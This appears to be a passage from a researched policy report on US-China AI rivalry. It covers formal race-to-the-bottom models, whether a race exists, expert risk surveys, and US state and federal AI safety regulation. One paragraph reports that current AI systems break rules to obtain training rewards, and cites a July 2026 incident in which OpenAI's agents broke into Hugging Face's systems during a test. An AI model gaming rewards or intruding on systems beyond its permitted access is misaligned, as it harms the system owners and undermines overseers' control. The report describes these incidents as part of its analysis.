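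Recent data suggest that the United States loses scientists because of restrictions and suspicion, but China does not gain all of them. Flynn and colleagues found that the students who avoided America became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries. China gains more from people who never left, many of whom would probably have stayed for the jobs anyway. Beijing's travel limits may also work against it, since ambitious engineers who expect to lose the right to travel have a reason to leave early. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, joked in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that going home to China might now be a one-way journey.

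### What this does to safety work

Scientists in the two countries still write papers together, although less readily than before. The number of joint US-Chinese papers across all fields grew for decades, then began to fall around 2021, partly because of the pandemic. The number of joint AI papers grew by only 2.1 per cent in 2021, the lowest rate in at least a decade, according to Stanford HAI. *Wired* counted 141 papers with authors in both countries at NeurIPS 2025, about 3 per cent of the total and slightly more than the year before.

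These counts don't separate safety research from other research. The clearest examples of shared safety work are small meetings. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior scientists such as Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who have agreed on dangers that no AI system should be allowed to pose. Researchers from both countries also helped write the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of priorities for safety research. Both projects continued through some of the worst years of the trade dispute, so rivalry does not make such work impossible.

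Company engineers, who know how the newest models behave, are the people most likely to be missing. Unlike a professor, who can discuss general principles, an engineer at DeepSeek can explain which safety test failed and why. If the reports of travel limits are right, that engineer now needs permission to attend a workshop abroad, and an American visa may be hard to get as well. Conferences are a weak substitute, and politics affects them too. According to *AI Research & Policy Brief*, a news aggregator, the organisers of NeurIPS 2026 barred papers from organisations under US sanctions, then apologised and reversed the ban after protests.

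The rivalry has also narrowed cooperation between government scientists. The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in 1979 that became the framework for joint work between their agencies. Under it, American and Chinese health researchers gave folic acid to pregnant women in China in the 1990s and showed that it prevents serious birth defects, which changed medical advice around the world. The agreement lapsed in August 2024. The two governments renewed it for five years that December, but only for basic research between government bodies. The new version adds protections for researchers' safety and rules on sharing data. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, which the US government defines to include AI and biotechnology.

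The exclusion is understandable, since American officials did not want to help China build better models or weapons. But people who study how AI systems fail work in the same field as people who make them more powerful, so a rule against cooperation in sensitive fields also keeps the two countries' safety specialists apart. Simon's proposal for narrow controls would have the same weakness unless it made an exception for safety research. The exclusion doesn't forbid universities or companies from cooperating, and most joint papers never depended on the agreement.

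Informal contact matters most when something has gone wrong and officials are reluctant to admit it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cut its staff in China from about 47 in early 2017 to about 14 by the start of the pandemic, according to Reuters. An American doctor who trained Chinese disease investigators from inside China's own agency was among those who left, in July 2019. Had she stayed, she might have heard about the first cases in Wuhan from colleagues before any official announcement. It's impossible to know whether she would have, or whether Washington would have acted on it. The CDC denied that the cuts had slowed its response.

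## Why might a race lower safety, and is there a race?

Researchers have built formal models of races in which each player wants to win but all of them suffer if the winner causes a disaster. Researchers can use these models to work out how a race would affect safety, but not to establish whether the United States and China are in one. Specialists disagree about whether they are.

### A model of racing teams

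The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and m, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is one minus the winner's safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

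A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real position of AI developers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. With nothing to tell them apart, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, d:

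1. Its chance of winning rises by d/m. If capability varies widely between teams (a large m), a small cut rarely changes who wins.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because it gets s rather than s × (1 − e). The cut therefore gains it d × s × e/m.
3. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by d. This costs it d/n.

The teams reach an equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, when the gain equals the loss. At that point, s = m/(n × e). Safety can't exceed 1, so teams choose complete safety whenever the formula gives a higher number.

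Two teams with m = 1 and e = 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, because it has a 50 per cent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. If both chose complete safety, a level of 1, each would expect 0.5. But neither can rely on the other to do so, because a team that drops to 0.9 while its rival stays at 1 wins about 60 per cent of the time and raises its expected payoff to 0.54. The rival then has a reason to cut safety too, and the cuts continue until both reach 0.5, where a further gain in speed no longer makes up for the added danger.

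If the two teams mind losing less, with e at 0.6, safety rises to about 0.83. If four teams compete instead of two, with e back at 1, safety falls to 0.25. Nobody can measure m or e for real countries, so these numbers are useful for the direction of each change, not as forecasts.

### Why knowing more about rivals can raise risk

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

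| Spread (m) | Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by cutting corners, and stronger teams have to allow for this. In the first row, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability, so even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5, and an average one chooses 0.25.

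When everyone's capability is public, how careful the leader can be depends on the size of its lead. If e is 1, the runner-up is willing to drop every precaution, so the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead. A leader with a capability of 0.9 and a rival at 0.1 can choose a safety level of 0.8, but a leader at 0.6 with a rival at 0.5 can choose only 0.1, which makes the chance of disaster 90 per cent. By this reasoning, DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was dangerous regardless of what the model could do, because American developers learned from it that their lead was small.

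When enmity is lower, as in the second row, full openness is safer than each team knowing only about itself, so it would be rash to conclude that developers should hide their progress. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that teams would need to agree to slow down together.

### What later models change

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states over a longer period. Each state's knowledge grows partly by luck, and each can deploy the technology now or wait to understand it better. In this model, a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A state that is behind, but still has a real chance of winning and would hate to lose, gambles on technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance with less danger. When the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind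 could not win even by cutting corners, that state holds back and the gap is safer than a tie. Export controls that left Chinese developers behind but still in contention could therefore create the most dangerous case.

In the same model, safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their riskiest version if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Just above that level, the state that is behind waits. An improvement that lowers the danger from slightly above 17 per cent to slightly below it makes each attempt safer but makes a disaster more likely overall, because both states now take the risk. Larger improvements reduce the overall danger. When enmity is high, smaller ones are more likely to help too, because the states would have deployed the technology anyway.

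*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives luck a bigger role than the original model, in which the team with the highest score always wins. Here that team only has better odds, and how much better depends on the race's "decisiveness". States cut safety to get ahead when a small lead almost guarantees victory, but are more careful when the outcome is mostly chance, because cutting safety then gains them little.

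This makes public knowledge of everyone's capability safer than private knowledge, because many states discover that they are far apart and compete less hard. The exception is when the race is very decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

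In another version of the model, the loser's experiments are dangerous too, as they would be if both countries tested risky systems during the race. Each state then takes less care because its own precautions only partly protect it. With two states, m and e both set to 1, and no luck involved, equilibrium safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if both states' precautions count equally.

The models differ on how information and close races affect safety, but more enmity does not make a race safer in any of them. Stafford and his colleagues therefore warn third countries against trying to widen or narrow the gap between great powers, and suggest that reducing hostility may work better.

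### Where the models fit states badly

Each model relies on assumptions that governments rarely meet. Emery-Xu and colleagues criticise Stafford's model for assuming that rivals know each other's level of knowledge, when both the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme were highly secret. Their own model, like the other two, has a single finish line, but AI companies release new systems every few months, and a company that comes second can still earn a great deal.

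States also don't choose a safety level the way a team in the model does. In the United States, private companies decide how much testing to do, within whatever rules exist. Precautions don't always slow a company down, and poor safety can also cause delays, as Anthropic apparently found when it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The model fits medicine even less well, because new drugs need a regulator's approval.

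The model's most important weakness may be its assumption that all players agree about the danger, when real governments disagree. A president who thinks an AI disaster is impossible will see little reason for precautions even without a rival, so weak safety rules alone are not evidence of a race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues support their model with several historical cases, including the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast when a bomb would be ready. They spent heavily on the project and carried out the first test in 1945, although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model's prediction that states take more risks as a race becomes more decisive. But the United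 States had entered the war in the meantime, which would have raised the urgency anyway, and the physicists' calculations had shown that ignition was improbable.

The missile race of the 1950s is more useful for thinking about China, because it shows that a government can badly misjudge its rival and behave as if a race were close when the rival is well behind. Soviet leaders boasted of mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, the US had discovered that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, compared with its own 40. The US kept building, and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

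### Is there a race?

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this as an example of an American belief that a race has already begun. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They also cite the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race narrative a dangerous fiction, "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

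Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is only about a race to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting world dominance. The two countries could still be competing hard over chips, markets and weapons, and China's industrial plans leave little doubt that they are. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he accepts that a leading country might one day be able to keep its advantage indefinitely, so he doesn't rule out that such a race could start.

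Much depends on what people expect the winner to gain. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three views:

- **Dominance:** the first country to build superintelligence can overpower all the others, because AI that improves itself turns a small lead into a permanent one.
- **Extinction:** people lose control of superintelligence, whoever builds it, and probably die out or lose power for good.
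- **Replacement:** AI takes over much human work, with large benefits and harms, but doesn't let one country defeat everyone else.

A government that expects dominance will mind losing very much and will think that small leads matter. The models predict the least safety under those conditions. A government that expects replacement has much less to fear from coming second. China's AI Plus targets, which are about how widely people use AI, best fit an expectation of replacement.

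Rendall and colleagues give three main reasons to doubt that an all-out race is under way. China isn't clearly talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. Secrecy and technology controls are less strict than they were in the nuclear arms race. And the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be surprising in a race for survival. American AI development also remains almost entirely private, unlike the Manhattan Project.

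Some of this evidence against a race is weaker than it looks. Public statements would not reveal a secret Chinese programme. Both countries have also been tightening controls, with the US placing new limits on remote access to chips in November 2026 and China reportedly limiting foreign travel by AI experts. Alibaba's chief executive has called artificial general intelligence the company's main objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite, so at least one large Chinese company shares the American goal. Chinese developers are also short of money and advanced chips, so China might appear not to be racing even if it wanted to.

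Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about who promotes the race narrative should also be treated with caution. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compare them to earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats. That is a good reason to check the companies' claims about China, but the claims can still be right. Chinese budgets or orders that gave superintelligence priority over the wider use of AI would be better evidence of a race. The published plans contain little such evidence beyond a brief mention of general AI.

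The evidence best supports the view that the two countries are competing over technology, trade and military strength, that some American companies and officials believe there is a race to superintelligence, and that Beijing has not clearly joined one. The belief can still do harm. American planners built missiles to counter a Soviet lead that did not exist, and Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing.

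### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers. One is that the country might lose, since at most one country can come first.

A race might also lead to war. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker state might be tempted to let machines decide on a nuclear launch. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides could overestimate their strength. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might even attack first. A crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, would also become more dangerous. The three authors are uncertain how likely war is. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries' nuclear weapons make a preventive attack very risky.

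The last danger is that people lose control of the AI. Racing leaves less time to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its designers intend, and it draws money and staff away from that work. It also encourages secrecy and makes joint research harder. Rendall and colleagues say current systems already break rules to get what their training rewards, and they cite investigations of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The incident supports their worry about control, but it doesn't show that competition with China contributed to the failure.

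They recommend that countries share solutions to the alignment problem even while competing. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But Stafford's model suggests that a partial fix could lead a government to deploy a system it had been holding back, so sharing is safest when the fix is thorough or when both countries are already using the technology.

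Supporters of racing reply that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down and work on safety without falling behind, though whether it would do so is also disputed.

### What AI experts expect

Between September and November 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. "Competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states release unsafe AI because they are racing, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity. Only two other risks, dangerous AI capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, scored as high.

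On average, the experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 per cent if governments and companies carried on as usual. The estimate fell to about 7 per cent if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. That was one of the largest falls for any risk, which may mean that experts think racing is easier to restrain than most dangers. Saeri and colleagues point out that it may also reflect the high starting figure. They didn't specify which efforts they meant, so each expert could imagine a different set.

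A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts specialised in AI risks, and some had nominated themselves, so they may worry more than their colleagues. Each rated the severity of risks only in their own field. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. The study is good evidence that people who study races take them seriously, but the percentages are opinions, with no record of past accuracy to support them.

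### Races between countries and races between companies

The survey question also combined competition between AI developers with competition between "state-like actors", so the 16.6 per cent can't show how much of the danger comes from rivalry with China and how much from rivalry inside the United States.

American companies would have plenty of reason to race one another even if China had no AI industry. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while everyone else shares the benefit. Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI, for example, was about products, not China.

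Under the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, four American companies that mind losing only moderately (e = 0.5, m = 1) would choose a safety level of 0.5, the same as two states that consider losing as bad as a disaster. Adding one Chinese company to the four lowers safety to 0.4. On these numbers, most of the pressure would remain if the Chinese competitor disappeared. The result would change if American companies feared losing to China much more than losing to one another, but the formula doesn't show whether they do.

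The race between companies and the race between countries also call for different remedies. Congress could require the same tests of every American developer, so that none fell behind the others by being careful. No authority can impose tests on both the United States and China, so they would need an agreement that each could verify. The Trump administration and other critics of regulation object that domestic rules would let foreign competitors catch up. If Congress accepts that argument, the race between American companies will go unregulated too.

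## Has competition with China weakened US rules on AI safety?

The United States has never had many binding rules on AI safety, so competition with China could weaken them only by removing a few requirements or blocking new ones. Since 2024, California's governor has vetoed a demanding safety bill, and President Trump has revoked the main federal reporting requirement and tried to stop states from writing their own rules. Federal officials have often cited the race with China. The evidence that it changed an outcome is strongest for a 2026 order on testing new models. Domestic causes may well have been enough to produce the other decisions, and several states have passed safety laws in the same years.

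### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to plan for catastrophes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would have had to be able to switch off models under their control and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. Legislators passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

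Newsom said that a law covering only large and expensive models could give people a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*. China was not among his main reasons for the veto. He opened his veto message by noting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), which suggests that he was thinking of the state's own industry.

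Some opponents of the bill cited China. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wanted federal rules instead, to preserve the American advantage over rivals such as China. He also warned that talented people would leave California. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. Business groups also urged a veto, and CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said afterwards that the bill would have endangered California's place as the global hub of AI. That objection is not necessarily about China, since California could also lose its place to another state, such as Texas.

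### The Biden order and the Action Plan

President Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the most capable models to share safety test results with the government before release. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement that promised American dominance in AI and models free of ideological bias.

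It was a coincidence that DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. A general belief that the US was in a race with China may have contributed to that promise, but the sudden alarm about Chinese models came too late to have influenced it.

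China featured prominently in the lobbying over the AI Action Plan of July 2025. OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition (both quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The plan, subtitled "Winning the Race", directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. It also sought economic growth and an end to what officials saw as political bias in models, so the race was one of several reasons for loosening rules. Its provisions on model evaluation and biosecurity show that officials did not think winning required dropping every precaution.

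### Overriding the states

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. The administration and its allies have tried to do this for AI since 2025, and have also tried to get a similar result without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) record most of the attempts:

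| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a House budget bill | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order to sue states and withhold some broadband money | Justice Department sued over Colorado's law; the state rewrote it before any court ruled |
| March 2026 | White House outline of a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Not law |
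| June 2026 | House discussion draft with a three-year override | 203 state lawmakers objected |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, with limits on new state duties for developers | A sponsor is rewriting it to spare stronger state laws |

Supporters of the ten-year ban warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. In November 2025 Trump posted that China could "easily catch" the United States if Congress did not set a single standard, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). His order the next month said American companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. But Mondaq's *Trump's AI Preemption Executive Order* (2025) says the order also aimed to avoid 50 different sets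 of rules, stop states from regulating business beyond their borders, and fight "woke AI".

Those aims, and much of the industry's lobbying, would make sense even if China had no AI industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, estimates that a federal override would save the government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. On a panel on 1 December, the association's president, Matt Schruers, argued mainly that differing rules are confusing and costly, especially for small companies (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

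The argument about China did not persuade the Senate in 2025, but the 99–1 vote to remove the ban on state AI laws exaggerates the opposition. Supporters of the ban, including Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Several Republicans had worried more about losing state protections for children than about China.

Federal pressure has been more effective on individual states. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026 with a weaker one that relies mainly on notifying people, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically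 opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a primary by more than two to one and plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

### The order that Trump delayed

On 21 May 2026, Trump postponed signing an order on frontier models a few hours before the ceremony. He said the United States was leading China and he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). The order would have asked developers to voluntarily show the government new models before release. One draft allowed officials up to 90 days, while some companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days (Gold and Holmes 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*).

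Twelve days later, Trump signed an order that asks for up to 30 days' access to frontier models (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026) but gives officials no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

This is better evidence than a campaign speech, because Trump stopped a measure that his own staff had prepared and gave China as the reason on the same day. But the companies had commercial reasons to want a shorter review, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both in talks with the White House, so they might have got one without any mention of China. The order also tightened federal policy, since Trump had not replaced Biden's reporting rule in the previous 16 months. China may have helped to weaken the order, but it was prompted by officials' alarm at how well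 Anthropic's Mythos model could find flaws in software.

### Brakes and guardrails

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of other companies agreed. Trump rejected the idea the next day. He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details, and said he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026)). A day later he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also claimed that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026)).

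Trump held to this position around his summit with Xi later that month. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is". On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to global warming and other supposed hoaxes (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On 29 September he said that governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

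Trump's tone softened in November. He told *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails" and said he was open to working on them with Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress that month. But he warned against rules that would leave the US in "a deep second position" and claimed that Chinese developers faced no such limits (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). That claim is wrong, since China has binding rules on algorithms and generative AI.

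At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. News reports differ on what kind of regulation he then said he opposed. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* give the word as "globalist", which would mean international rules. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives it as "robust", which would also include American laws.

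The size of the American lead seems to have made no difference to Trump's conclusion. In November 2025 he opposed state rules because China could easily catch up, and in September 2026 he opposed brakes because the United States was "leading China by a lot". In the racing model where every team's capability is public, a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful. Trump reached the same conclusion from a small lead and a large one, so he probably has other reasons for it. His comparison with hoaxes suggests that he doesn't believe the danger is serious. If so, he would see little need for brakes even without a rival.

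### The race as an argument against regulation

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks that politicians and companies use the race as a tool against regulation. He calls their argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the claim that a country must give up safety oversight in order to win. He doesn't dispute that AI matters for national security. He asks whether deregulation would make a country more secure, and finds that three things would have to be true:

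1. A country that gains a lead by deregulating can keep it. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.
2. Rules slow developers down considerably. Abiri replies that good rules can speed up development by reducing uncertainty, and that investment often flows to regulated markets.
3. Extra speed adds more to security than missing safeguards take away. Abiri expects the opposite, because weakly regulated models would help people to spread disinformation, attack computer systems and build biological weapons, and might later escape human control.

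In his view the argument survives because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories.

The best reply uses Abiri's own evidence. If capabilities spread within months, an American rule can't keep them from criminals for long, because criminals can switch to a Chinese open-weight model. The rule would still slow American developers but would provide less protection. This is a strong objection to some rules against misuse. It is much weaker against rules meant to prevent accidents or loss of control, since those rules make American systems safer whatever Chinese developers do.

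A lead of a few months can also be useful, because it can give companies enough time to repair their software before attackers have a similar tool. This is why Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of companies before any public release. But Anthropic used its lead to hold the product back, so the example hardly supports developing AI quickly regardless of the risks.

Abiri's claim about costs is the hardest to settle. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules, including one review that found they generally had small effects on competitiveness. Those rules applied to established industries such as car making, and a three-month wait sets a company back more in a field where competitors release new models every few months. Publishing a safety plan sets it back far less. Companies benefit from the argument that safety rules hurt competitiveness, which is a reason to check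 it, and the result will depend on the rule.

### Rules that advanced anyway

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an AI safety law, SB 53, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. By the time he signed it, DeepSeek had made Chinese competition a far bigger concern. If that concern had been the reason for the veto, Newsom should have been more reluctant to sign SB 53. But SB 53 is much easier to comply with than SB 1047, so he may have been waiting for a less demanding law.

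New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. The final version resembles California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators have also taken up frontier safety in SB 315. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although the CCIA had asked him to veto it.

In Congress, the House discussion draft of June 2026 combined safety duties with the three-year override of state laws. It would have made developers publish their plans for catastrophic risks and submit to independent audits, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). It also authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ten times the maximum Congress allowed it in fiscal 2024. Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, supported federal rules but used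 China to argue against state ones. She said the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through 50 state laws, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports.

The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. It would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk for developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, presented it as a way to keep the United States "the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). His Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, released an outline of a stronger version in November. It would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build new models, but Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and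 colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Senators from both parties were preparing their own safety bill in September (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). None of these bills had become law by early December.

Trump signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies on 29 September, three days after ruling out brakes on AI. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that an independent committee overseeing the work is to meet by 31 January 2027. The accord is a weak safety constraint. Auditors cost money and may find problems that delay a product, but although Trump calls the accord morally binding, a company that ignores it would face no legal penalty.

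### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped this promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. As Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company no longer intends to pause unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

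Anthropic is describing race dynamics here, but it doesn't identify the rival. Its closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, are American companies that sell to the same customers, recruit the same engineers and release models of similar ability. OpenAI had adopted a comparable clause in April 2025. It lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protection, and it doesn't mention any country either.

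Amodei's later proposals also suggest that American rivals mattered most. In a November 2026 essay, he called for mandatory risk assessments and audits, and for limits on advanced models that fail safety requirements, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). Such a law in the US would apply to OpenAI but not DeepSeek, so a company that feared China most would have less reason to want it.

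Competition with China probably had an indirect effect on Anthropic's new policy. When Anthropic announced the policy, it complained that government action on safety had been slow and that policymakers had come to care more about competitiveness. If fear of China helped keep Congress from passing rules that bind every American developer, it left Anthropic exposed to competition from the others. Amodei has also long supported chip controls on China, so he takes that rivalry seriously. Internal records from before February 2026 would be needed to establish which competitors Anthropic's managers were discussing. Without them, competition between companies is the simpler explanation.

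### What the public wants

The public seems to favor safety over speed. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States and 2,036 in China. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, which differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other two choices.

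Respondents in the United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety in the survey. Respondents in China also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Highly educated, well-paid professionals and managers gave safety less priority than other people did, which may help explain why policy differs from public opinion. But the survey did not tell respondents that safety rules might help a rival, so people who prefer safety in general may change their minds when a politician mentions China.

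Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested a related effect in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, published in 2019. Some respondents read a nationalist case for leading in AI, and others read a warning about an arms race. All of them then rated how much they agreed with investing more in military AI and with cooperating with China. Those who read the warning agreed more with cooperation than with investment. The survey is old and included no questions about testing or safety laws. In a better experiment, researchers would ask everyone about the same testing rule, after telling a random half that it might let China catch up.

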